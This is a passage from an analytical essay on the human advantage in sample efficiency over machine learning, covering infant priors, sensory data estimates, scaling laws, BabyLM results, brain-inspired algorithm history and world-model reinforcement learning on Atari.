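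A prior that a person learned in infancy is itself a product of the learning algorithm. Dubey and colleagues noticed that the most useful assumptions in their games are roughly the ones that babies acquire first. Infants expect objects to hold together and move as wholes by about two months, but recognise particular objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. A two-month-old has had very little waking experience, so either evolution supplied the idea of an object or the baby learned it remarkably fast. The algorithm accounts for less of the human advantage only if evolution supplied the idea.

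### What the senses supply

A child also sees, hears and touches things, which the word count leaves out. Yann LeCun illustrated this in 2024 by estimating how much visual data a four-year-old has received. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes per second for each fibre and 16,000 waking hours to get about 1.15 million gigabytes. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, holds 20,000 gigabytes. By this count the child has received 57 times as much data as the language model, and by age twelve the ratio would be about 170.

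Several of these inputs are too generous to the child. Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second through a million fibres, which is 10 *bits* per fibre, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see much the same scene, so the second adds perhaps a fifth to the total and doesn't double it. Over 200 million waking seconds, the visual input then comes to about 300,000 gigabytes. Against a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, which takes up 80,000 gigabytes, the child's advantage falls to about 4 times. Text is easy to compress, though, and if each token carries only about 4 bits of information, the advantage is about 15 times. (A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would give 10 and 40.)

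A twelve-year-old has received more raw data than a large language model, though not vastly more, and the difference may not explain much. Byrnes points out that congenitally blind people are about as competent as sighted people, except where the missing sense is directly relevant, and he thinks the same is true of deafblind people. If vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, as he estimates, a blind child learns to talk, reason and make friends while receiving at most about 3,000 gigabytes by the age of twelve, between a seventh and a twenty-seventh of the size of the text corpus.

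Blind people are strong evidence that the quantity of sensory data does not explain much of the human advantage. Deafblind people are weaker evidence, because there are few of them and many lost their sight or hearing after infancy. Helen Keller, the usual example, could see and hear until she was nineteen months old. A small amount of touch and movement may also be more useful than a large amount of video, because a child who pushes a cup learns what pushing does. If so, the value would lie in how the child gathers and uses data, and the quantity would explain very little.

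### What a bigger network saves

The brain's size gives a correction that one can calculate, at least for language models. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained, the prediction error is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is again the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that no model of this kind could remove.

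The question is how far D can shrink as N grows, with L unchanged. Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D. At the best split of a fixed budget, making the network 1% larger and the data 1% smaller should neither help nor hurt, so the two changes in error must cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term. If the network became infinitely large, the size term would vanish, and the data term could grow to 1 + β/α times its old value. Because that term varies as 1/D^β, the data needed would fall by a factor of

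(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Besiroglu and colleagues found in 2024 that the original team had fitted the constants badly. Their corrected values are α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, with A about 482, B about 2,085 and E about 1.82. The corrected exponents give a factor of 7.1, while the original exponents, about 0.34 and 0.28, give about 8.5, so the correction hardly affects the conclusion.

Real models aren't exactly at the best split. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which by this formula is rather a lot of data for its size. Its size term is 0.044 and its data term is 0.032. Their sum is 2.4 times the data term alone, so an infinitely large Llama would need about 11 times less data to do as well, since 2.4^(1/0.3658) is about 11. That is still about 1.4 trillion tokens, or some ten thousand times the words a child hears. If each of the brain's roughly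 150 trillion synapses counts as one weight, a Llama of that size would need about 9 times less data, compared with 11 times less for an infinitely large one.

These numbers are uncertain, partly because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to about 16 billion weights and 500 billion tokens. Llama is well outside that range, and a brain-sized network is about ten thousand times larger than anything in it. Nobody knows how many weights are equivalent to a synapse. The cap near 7 or 11 also doesn't apply to a network that is far too small for its data. This may matter in driving, where the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each, which is nearly 5,000 times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

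Byrnes would object to applying the formula to brains. In an earlier post, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, he saw no reason why a fundamentally different learning algorithm should follow the scaling laws of deep networks. He grants that the picture of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent, but rejects it, partly because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He may well be right, but his objection doesn't show that size explains the human advantage. By the formula, a transformer would gain about a factor of ten in sample efficiency from being as large as a brain. If brains gain more from their size than transformers would, the difference is due to the prior or the algorithm.

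### Models trained on a child's ration of words

Since 2023, researchers have trained language models on about as many words as a child hears. In the yearly BabyLM Challenge, entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps both limits for the 2026 contest.

The models do best at grammar. BLiMP tests this with pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model's score is how often it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the entries fell short of both Llama and people.

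Models trained on little text do worst on tests of knowledge about how the world works. One such test, EWoK, measures whether a model can distinguish a plausible continuation of a situation from an implausible one. The official GPT-2 baseline in this year's 10-million-word track scores 50.6% on it, according to *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Ten times as much text may not help. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a French model that was trained on 100 million words and scored between 49.9% and 51.0% on a translated version. Neither extra Wikipedia text chosen for the test nor retrieved information added to the prompt made a difference.

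Other tests on this year's leaderboard look similar. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compared ten entries in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September. BLiMP scores ran from 67% to 73%. Scores for tracking an object as it moves ran from 17% to 29%, and guessing among five answers would have scored 20% in the 2025 version of that test. Scores for everyday physical common sense ran from 36% to 41%, and guessing would score 37.5%. Yang and colleagues' own model, which an automated research system designed, is in first place by less than half a point.

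Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) observe in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that models trained on realistic child-sized corpora generally stay below human level even on tests of syntax. They also argue that the contest resembles childhood less than it seems to. Transcribed speech made up only about 19% of the training data for the 2024 winner, and the rules now allow ten passes over the text, while a child hears each sentence once.

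The organisers defended repeated passes over the data on the grounds that people remember what they hear and can keep learning from the memory. Byrnes disagrees. He argues that a person replaying a memory is mostly not attending to the senses, so the replay replaces new data instead of adding to it. Sleep is a difficulty for this argument, because the hippocampus replays recent experience during sleep, when there is little new data to replace. Even so, it would be strange to say that a machine that goes through a text ten times and a child who hears it once have had the same amount of data.

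BabyLM nonetheless weakens the raw ratio as evidence of a human advantage in learning language. If ordinary methods can learn much of English grammar from 100 million words, models must mostly learn something else from the trillions of extra words. The failures on world knowledge are harder to interpret, because a child learns about keys and drawers by handling them, and the models have only text. Adding pictures might help settle this, but the 2025 track for text and images drew a single entry, which scored below the organisers' baselines. The organisers think the image data they supplied may be part of the reason.

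Charpentier and colleagues wanted to replace some of their tests with simpler ones that rely on a model's ability to learn from its prompt, but found that models trained on so little text could not do this reliably. They cite evidence that the necessary internal circuits appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A twelve-year-old can learn a new game or word from a few examples after hearing about 130 million tokens' worth of words, which is 20 to 40 times less.

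### Eighteen years of life, then 30 hours of driving

Driving is the best test of the idea that priors explain nearly all of the human advantage. Byrnes challenged people to find an algorithm that could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of virtual experience, and he is sure none exists.

The LessWrong essayist would enlarge EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system that plans with a learned world model, and train it on about two years of driving. The enlarged version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer.

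Two years on the road, day and night, is about 17,500 hours. That is nearly 600 times the teenager's practice, but much less than the roughly 100,000 hours an eighteen-year-old has been awake. The imagined system could therefore be called hundreds of times less efficient than a person or several times more efficient, depending on whether childhood counts as training data for driving. Byrnes's version avoids the problem by giving the machine a childhood too. He thinks no present algorithm can carry over enough from that childhood to make 30 hours of practice sufficient. The essayist, who thinks engineers still lack some ideas for training world models that generalize, comes close to conceding this.

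Byrnes's argument that somebody would already have used such an algorithm is reasonable but not conclusive. Nobody has assembled eighteen years of suitable virtual experience, and a learner that passed the test but was too large to fit in a car would be of limited use to a car company. The essayist also doubts that this route would be easier than the one Waymo and Tesla have taken. But a company could train the large system in a datacentre and use it to teach a smaller one. Both firms also already train in simulators that learned from real driving, so the lack of a learned simulator can't be what is holding them back.

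In his earlier post, Byrnes wrote more generally that similar learning algorithms running on similar data should produce similarly capable systems, so an algorithm like the brain's should have the brain's sample efficiency. He was working from assumptions that he said he didn't exactly believe, including that human intelligence has a "secret sauce" and that it is a learning algorithm. The principle is hard to dispute if the systems also have similar priors. But if evolution supplies much of what makes a child learn quickly, an engineer who had only the algorithm would get a slower learner.

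### What is left

The corrections overlap, so multiplying them all together and reducing the raw ratio by the result would count some effects twice. It is safer to take cases that allow a rough like-for-like comparison and see how much of the human advantage remains in each.

In the 2018 game experiment, a gap of about 120 times remained after masking. For learning from examples in a prompt, the gap is 20 to 40 times.

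For language in general, GPT-3 is a fairer match for a twelve-year-old than the latest models. Its prose was at least as fluent, though it often had a worse grasp of what it was writing about. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, or about 2,250 times the child's words. GPT-3 was already large for that amount of data, so by the Chinchilla formula even an infinitely large model would need more than a third as much data to do as well, which leaves a ratio of about 800. Repeating the text reduces the data needed by another factor of four, which lowers the ratio to about 200.

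None of these figures measures the learning algorithm alone. They also include the effects of the knowledge that Dubey's players kept, whatever the senses contribute, and innate rewards such as curiosity. Removing these effects would lower the algorithm's share. But removing every prior would understate that share, because people used the algorithm to learn some of those priors as babies.

The learning algorithm therefore probably accounts for a factor of about 10 to 1,000 of the human advantage, with a best guess near 100. The factor would be near the low end if evolution supplies most of what babies seem to know, and near the high end if babies learn most of it, as Byrnes's hypothesis of learning from scratch implies. Ordinary engineering could close a tenfold gap, especially at a laboratory willing to use more computation on each example, so a thousandfold gap would be much better evidence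 that machine learning lacks something basic.

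## Where past learning algorithms came from

If machine learning does lack something basic, its history may indicate where engineers will find it. Zador and colleagues read that history very differently from Gershman. To compare the cases fairly, it helps to ask three questions about each algorithm: what people already knew about the brain, what engineers added, and whether the algorithm would probably have appeared without the brain evidence. Nobody can be sure of the third answer, but a similar idea reached by another route is a useful clue.

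### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks recognise a pattern wherever it appears in a picture. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* describes them as perhaps the most celebrated success of exchange between neuroscience and machine learning. Their history begins in 1959, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Each neuron responded only to light in a certain part of the visual field, called its receptive field. "Simple cells" responded to a pattern in one exact place, while "complex cells" tolerated small shifts in its position. In the 1960s Hubel and Wiesel proposed that the visual system is a hierarchy, in which cells at each stage respond to more complicated features over a wider area.

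Fukushima (1980) built the neocognitron, a computer model of this hierarchy, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK. He wanted to understand how the brain recognises patterns, and thought it almost impossible to find out from physiological experiments alone. He also had a practical problem in mind, which was that machines for reading printed characters and his own earlier network both made mistakes when a character was out of position.

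The neocognitron alternates two kinds of layer, which correspond roughly to simple and complex cells. The first kind holds many copies of each feature detector, each covering a different part of the image. A cell in the second kind responds if any detector in a small area finds its feature, so a slight shift in the pattern makes little difference. This works only if all the copies have the same connection strengths. So whenever learning changed one copy, Fukushima's program made the same change to all the others. He admitted that it was "not known" whether real synapses do this, but he thought the orderly way fish and amphibians regrow connections between the eye and the brain hinted that they might.

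Gershman points out that the recordings already contradicted the assumption that the visual cortex is a sheet of identical detectors. In their 1959 paper, Hubel and Wiesel reported that the receptive fields of simple cells varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. In 1974 they showed that receptive fields get larger away from the centre of gaze. The assumption was still very valuable because it allowed weight sharing, in which many units use a single set of weights.

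LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained a network to read digits from zip codes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York. Its first layer had 59,904 connections but only 104 separate weights, because the 576 units in each of its four groups shared the same 26 weights. The whole network had 98,442 connections and 2,578 separate weights. A network with fewer weights to learn is more likely to generalize correctly from limited examples. This one trained on fewer than 10,000 digits and had a 1% error rate on new zip-code digits when it rejected about 9% of them as unclear.

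LeCun and colleagues justified weight sharing by the task, arguing that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in other parts too. They noted that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had described the technique in 1986. They called part of their design "reminiscent" of the neocognitron, but trained it by backpropagation instead of Fukushima's rule, and they cited no recordings from brains. In Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* (2024), however, the neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow recalled LeCun saying that Hubel and Wiesel had inspired him.

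Convolutional networks would probably have appeared without Hubel and Wiesel's recordings, perhaps some years later. At about the time of the first recordings, the mathematician Oliver Selfridge proposed a scheme called Pandemonium, described in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*. Imaginary demons detected parts of a letter and screamed to other demons, who detected combinations of parts. Selfridge was thinking about vision in the brain, but he came up with a hierarchy of features without Hubel and Wiesel's data. Companies that made character readers also had a strong reason to look for a method that still worked when a character shifted position.

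The convolutional network is also an odd precedent for a new learning algorithm, because Fukushima took an arrangement of layers from the brain, which is part of the prior. LeCun's version learned by backpropagation.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning is a better precedent because it is a learning algorithm in the strict sense. Let V be the learner's prediction of future reward in a given situation. After each step, the learner corrects its last prediction:

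V(now) ← V(now) + α × [r + γ × V(next) − V(now)]

Here r is the reward received on that step, α sets how fast the learner changes its predictions, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. The part in square brackets is the prediction error.

Suppose a dog hears a bell, then sees a light, then gets food worth 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let both predictions start at zero. On the first trial, the dog learns nothing when the light follows the bell, because the light doesn't predict anything yet. When the food comes, the error is 1 − 0 = 1, so V(light) rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the light already predicts 0.5 when it follows the bell. The error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so V(bell) rises to 0.25 before the food arrives. The food then raises V(light) to 0.75. With more trials, both predictions approach 1.

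The rule also explains why a dog that already associates a light with food can learn to respond to a bell that has only come before the light. Pavlov described this effect in the 1920s, so some of the evidence for such a rule existed decades before anyone wrote it down.

Gershman makes a similar argument using two publications by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Their first major paper on classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, appeared in 1981. Their 1990 book chapter on the subject relied on largely the same experiments but used temporal-difference learning, because in the meantime they had worked out what problem a reinforcement learner has to solve. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto should have found the algorithm in 1981.

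This is good evidence that data alone was not enough, but the break between 1981 and 1990 is less sharp than it sounds. Gershman counts a 1978 paper by Sutton, whose title includes the phrase "a neuronal theory of learning", among the works that formalized the theory. Sutton and Barto also followed neuroscience and considered whether neurons could run their learning rules. They were thinking about brains all along, though no brain recording contained the rule they were looking for.

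The dopamine findings came too late to contribute to temporal-difference learning. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published their well-known paper on dopamine and prediction error in 1997, about a decade after the algorithm, so a lack of funding for neural recordings would hardly have delayed it. Engineers had also been using similar methods before anyone understood why they worked. In the 1950s, for example, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that adjusted its evaluation of a position toward its evaluation of positions further ahead. Somebody would therefore probably have found temporal-difference learning without the animal experiments, though perhaps later.

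### Backpropagation, replay, dropout and the transformer

Backpropagation is an application of calculus that, according to Quanta Magazine, "wasn't directly based in neuroscience". Quanta credits the computer scientist Paul Werbos with devising it as a way to train deeper networks, and says Hinton and colleagues showed how to use it in an influential 1986 paper. But the neural networks it trains owe much more to brain science. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple logic devices. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb argued that the brain learns largely by changing the connections between neurons, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicized a machine that learned by adjusting its weights. The science historian Matthew Cobb calls the McCulloch–Pitts picture of the nervous system "complete rubbish", so an idea about the brain evidently doesn't have to be accurate to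 be useful to engineers.

Experience replay became famous in 2013, when DeepMind used it in a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Replay reused past data and broke up long runs of nearly identical frames. Hassabis and colleagues trace the method to theories of memory, but the dates make this doubtful. DeepMind's 2013 paper credits it to Long-Ji Lin, who used it in the early 1990s to speed up reinforcement learning. The best-known theory of how the hippocampus replays memories to the neocortex appeared in 1995, when engineers already had the technique. The theory may well have encouraged DeepMind to use it.

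Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which makes a network less likely to memorize its examples. The Transmitter says it "draws inspiration from the brain's use of stochastic processes", but the 2014 paper that gave the fullest account of dropout motivated it with a theory of why sexual reproduction evolved. According to this theory, genes that have to work with a random set of partners can't depend too closely on any one of them, and the same should be true of units in a network. The connection with the brain is therefore weak, and adding noise to prevent memorization was already familiar in statistics.

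The transformer owes even less to the brain. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) attributes its success to how it uses computers. A recurrent network has to read a text in order, with each step waiting for the one before, so a text twice as long takes twice as many steps. During training, a transformer can process all the words at once, though the total work grows with the square of the length. The paper estimates from the original translation experiments that earlier designs needed 20 to 50 times as much computation to do as well. On the 2024 panel, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google predicted that neuroscientists would find something like the transformer's central operation in the brain. Such a finding would confirm the design years after its invention.

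| Algorithm or design | Relation to brain research | Likely to have appeared without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Inspiration | Uncertain, and perhaps decades later |
| Convolutional networks | Inspiration | Probably, some years later |
| Temporal-difference learning | Inspiration from psychology, then confirmation by dopamine recordings | Probably |
| Backpropagation | Independent invention | Yes, once people had neural networks |
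| Experience replay | Independent invention, with later encouragement from theories of memory | Almost certainly |
| Dropout | Independent invention, or very loose inspiration | Almost certainly |
| Transformer | Independent invention | Yes |

Nothing in the table counts as copying a measured rule.

### The case for loose inspiration

Anthony Zador, who led the white paper on NeuroAI, said on the 2024 panel that every significant advance except the transformer had come from looking deeply at neuroscience. This is hard to defend as a claim about where particular algorithms came from, since it leaves out backpropagation. But he also made the more modest claim that when engineers run into an obstacle, he expects people who have thought hard about how the brain deals with similar problems to get past it. He does not expect the next breakthrough to come from a paper about some molecule in the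 synapse.

On this view, neuroscience has mattered mostly by influencing what people chose to work on. Agüera y Arcas told the panel that AI had gone badly for many years because its mainstream ignored neuroscience, and that it began to progress again when the two reconnected. Computers also became much faster over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the reconnection helped. But neural networks were out of favour for much of the time after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about their limitations, and engineers who knew that brains were networks had an extra reason to keep working on them.

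Many of the pioneers did know something about brains or behaviour. Rosenblatt and Rumelhart were psychologists. Hinton and Sutton took their first degrees in psychology, and Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Some researchers still draw on both fields. Kim Stachenfeld, a DeepMind researcher who trained as a neuroscientist, told the panel that she draws on neuroscience even in purely AI work. She called this a weak claim, because everyone gets ideas from their own background.

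This is a fair defence of neuroscience, but most of these people trained in psychology. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) likewise calls the influence of neuroscience on AI "undeniable" and gives reinforcement learning as an example, though the evidence it cites is research on animal learning and conditioning. Also, engineers don't need new measurements of the brain to be encouraged by how well it learns.

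Alexandre Pouget, who founded the conference with Zador, agreed that neuroscience once had a great influence on AI but objected that Zador's examples were 40 or 50 years old. He thought it would be hard to name a modern idea from neuroscience that was influencing AI, but said he could give a very long list of ideas that had gone from AI to neuroscience.

### What has improved language models since 2020

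Recent studies of progress in language models let us check Pouget's claim. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, that is a gain of roughly 22,000 times.

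Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. They also compared transformers with the LSTM, a recurrent network that was the standard choice for language before 2017. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they could account for a gain of about 3,360 times:

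| Change | Gain in compute efficiency | Share of the total (on a log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better division of computation between network size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The numbers are rough because the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for the comparison had only 29 million weights. The transformer's benefit also depends heavily on scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The figure of 352 comes from extending that trend a long way.

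The transformer dates from 2017, so the largest single gain since 2020 in this account is the better division of computation, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula and did not draw on brain research. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a further gain of about 2 times from mixture-of-experts designs, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. Sanderson and colleagues trace this idea to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs and colleagues. It resembles the division of labour between areas of the brain, but also that in an office, and its recent success depended on engineers learning to spread these parts across many chips.

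*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that went into pretraining two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett wanted to know how much computation each had taken to develop, but the list also helps trace where the ideas came from. Twenty-six date from 2020 or later. Sixteen of the 36 save memory or time or spread training across more chips. Most of the rest adjust the transformer, prepare text, divide up a computing budget or change what the model has to predict. None has an obvious source in brain research, though mixture of experts comes closest. The list leaves out closed models and everything after pretraining.

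That last omission is important, because developers have since made large gains by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times more pretraining computation. This is the best candidate for a recent gain with roots in the study of animals, since it relies on learning from reward. But those roots are mostly in psychology and are decades old. Based on public work, Pouget appears to be right about language models.

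### How far the record can be projected forward

The record is a weaker guide because engineers were mostly looking for methods that made good use of growing amounts of computation, rather than for sample efficiency. The studies of progress also measure compute efficiency, so a method that halved the data needed but doubled the computation would count as a step backwards. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues advised developers to train smaller networks on more data than was usual at the time, which improved compute efficiency but made sample efficiency worse.

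*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that algorithms may work best at large scale because developers were scaling up computation when they created them. The same reasoning applies to data. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs without dropout, and they note that this is also common for transformers trained on web text, because with so much text the models memorize very little of it. This supports the LessWrong essay's explanation of why language models learn inefficiently. If suitable data becomes scarce, engineers may quickly find some ways to train with less.

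Weight sharing, replay and dropout all reduced the amount of data needed for learning. Engineers developed all three, although the network that made weight sharing famous had a layout partly inspired by the visual cortex. This slightly favours machine learning as the source of a more sample-efficient algorithm. But engineers already had these methods when they built the systems that still need perhaps a hundred times too much data, so the record gives little reason to expect that more inventions of this size would be enough.

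The lack of copying is also weaker evidence than it seems, because neuroscientists have rarely had a measured learning rule to copy. The main exception is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse gets stronger or weaker depending on which of the two neurons it connects fires first. Neuroscientists measured it in detail in the late 1990s, and researchers have since programmed it into many networks, but it has not displaced backpropagation. One disappointing attempt is little evidence about what would happen if neuroscientists could measure how the whole cortex assigns credit.

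None of the seven cases in the first table came from copying the brain. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives a rough starting estimate of (0 + 1)/(7 + 2), or about 11%, for the chance that the next major algorithm will come from copying the brain. The cases are neither independent nor a random sample, and neuroscientists nominated several of them, so the list, if anything, favors neuroscience. The estimate should be higher if new brain maps and recordings can reveal a learning rule that older methods could not, and lower if engineers' current work on world models and continual learning is already closing the gap.

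## Model-based reinforcement learning and world models

Engineers usually test sample efficiency in video games because they can count how much experience a program has had. Many of the most sample-efficient programs learn a world model and use it to get more training out of each step they take in the game. MuZero and EfficientZero use the model to look ahead before each move, while Dreamer trains on experience simulated by the model.

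### How MuZero and EfficientZero look ahead

AlphaGo, which DeepMind described in 2016, was the first program to beat a professional Go player. It combined neural networks with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. The search used the rules of Go to determine where each move would lead. MuZero (2020) learns to predict the results of moves, so it can plan in games without being given the rules. EfficientZero (2021) is a version of MuZero that needs much less play. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to simulated robots.

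EfficientZero uses one network to encode the picture on the screen as a state, a list of numbers meant to keep whatever matters for playing. Another network takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next state. The program can feed the predicted state back into this network to look several moves ahead without acting in the game. Two more networks estimate, for any state, how likely each action is to be the right one (the policy) and how much future reward to expect (the value).

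The program then searches. It scores a sequence of two actions by adding up the predicted rewards and the value of the state at the end, counting later rewards for less:

score = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × V

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program is in a maze. It predicts that going left will bring nothing on the first step, 1 point on the second, and then a state worth 2. Left scores 0 + 0.9 + 1.62 = 2.52. Going right would bring 1 point at once, then nothing, then a state worth 1, for a score of 1.81. The search ranks left higher, although right brings a point sooner.

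Next, the networks train on the results of the search. If the policy had given left a probability of only 30%, training raises that probability and moves the value of the current state toward the search's estimate. The next search starts from better guesses, so it can find even better moves. The program learns something about going left at that spot even if it has never done so.

EfficientZero trains its model by comparing each predicted reward with the real one, and each predicted state with the state that its encoder produces from the next real screen. MuZero did not compare states, so it had to learn how a game works from rewards, values and moves alone, which carry little information about most of what happens on the screen.

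Finally, the program re-analyses old experience. A fast learner's records soon become outdated, because the rewards that followed an early move partly reflect how badly it was playing at the time. The program therefore searches again from each stored screen, using its current model and policy. A poor model would make these new estimates inaccurate, so EfficientZero V2 relies more on real rewards early in training and for recent experience.

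### How Dreamer practises in imagination

Dreamer also stores its experience and learns a world model from it, but mostly uses the model as a substitute for the game. Starting from a stored moment, the policy chooses an action and the model predicts what would happen, and this repeats for perhaps 15 steps. The policy learns from the rewards in these imagined sequences, and a value network estimates the rewards that would have come after the last step. Dreamer then plays the real game for a while with the improved policy, adds the new experience to its store, and updates the model.

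If an agent starts one 15-step sequence from each of 100,000 stored moments, it gets 1.5 million imagined steps. It can start from the same moments again as soon as its policy changes, because the new policy will make different choices. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which an agent needs the real environment only for building the model. But the model's errors build up from step to step, and Wang and colleagues suspect that even 15 steps may be too many.

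*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a curriculum. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at 20 steps a second. An experienced human player takes about 20 minutes to find one.

### Two hours of Atari

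The standard test of sample efficiency in games is Atari 100k. A program gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play per game. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports that the human scores come from a player who had a similar amount of practice, so the program and the human learn from about the same amount of data, though they start with different priors. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 matches the human.

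| Program | Learns a world model? | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | Yes | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| MuZero (2020) | Yes | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Yes | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Yes | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| BBF (2023) | No | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Yes | 2.43 | 1.29 |

EfficientZero V2 beat the human on 15 of the 26 games. Its mean score suggests a stronger result because five games, including Breakout and Demon Attack, account for about two-thirds of the total. On Private Eye, it scored about 100 points against the human's 70,000. The player in that game is a detective who has to search many scenes, and a program that never leaves the first one finds only a small reward. EfficientZero V2 scored zero on Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road before it earns any points.

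Progress on this test has been slow since then. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, reached a mean of 1.80 and a median of 1.05 without a world model, and beat the human on 14 of the 26 games. Their comparison leaves out EfficientZero V2, whose mean and median are both higher. The program in *Mixture-of-World Models* did not improve on the best score, but it reached 110% of the human score with one agent for all the games, which is a real advance because most other programs train a separate agent for each.

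BBF comes close to the top score on Atari 100k without using a world model to plan or practise, which weakens the case for world models. It reuses its stored experience many times and regularly resets part of its network so that early training does not limit later learning. A good part of the progress on Atari 100k may therefore come from training more heavily on the same data, whether or not the program has a model of the game.

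The test is also fairly easy. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) notes that all the games are deterministic, so the same actions always have the same results. Programs do much worse when levels vary. Chen and colleagues also trained their method on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. After 25 million steps, the method averaged only 0.40 on new levels, on a scale where 1 is roughly a perfect score.

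### Good players with bad world models

If a program has learned how a game works, somebody else should be able to learn the game from its world model. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tried this with five agents that learn in roughly the way Dreamer does. They trained each agent normally, froze its world model, and then trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside the frozen model. Here is how the policies did in the real game, where results run from −21 to 21:

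| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The models made obvious mistakes in Pong. The ball vanished or reversed direction in mid-air, or a paddle did not respond to its controls. When Lu and colleagues repeated the test with four of the agents on all 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse in at least 22.

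Lu and colleagues suggest that the original policies got so good because the model only has to be right about situations close to those the policy currently meets. Real play keeps correcting the model in those situations, and the model supplies variations on recent experience. On this account, the process is closer in spirit to model-free learning. To test the idea, they froze the models at earlier points and let the policies continue learning. Two agents got worse, as the idea predicts, a third got slightly worse, a fourth did not get worse, and the last gave mixed results. They trained each agent only once, so I consider the explanation plausible but not established.

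They also found a partial remedy: penalising the model more heavily for errors in the part of the picture that contains the ball. This improved the policies learned inside four of the five models, though the best still averaged only −1. The remedy also required a person to tell the model that the ball matters, which people playing Pong don't need to be told. A learner that could work out for itself which parts of a scene to model carefully would have an important ability that these models lack.

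### Paying for data with computation

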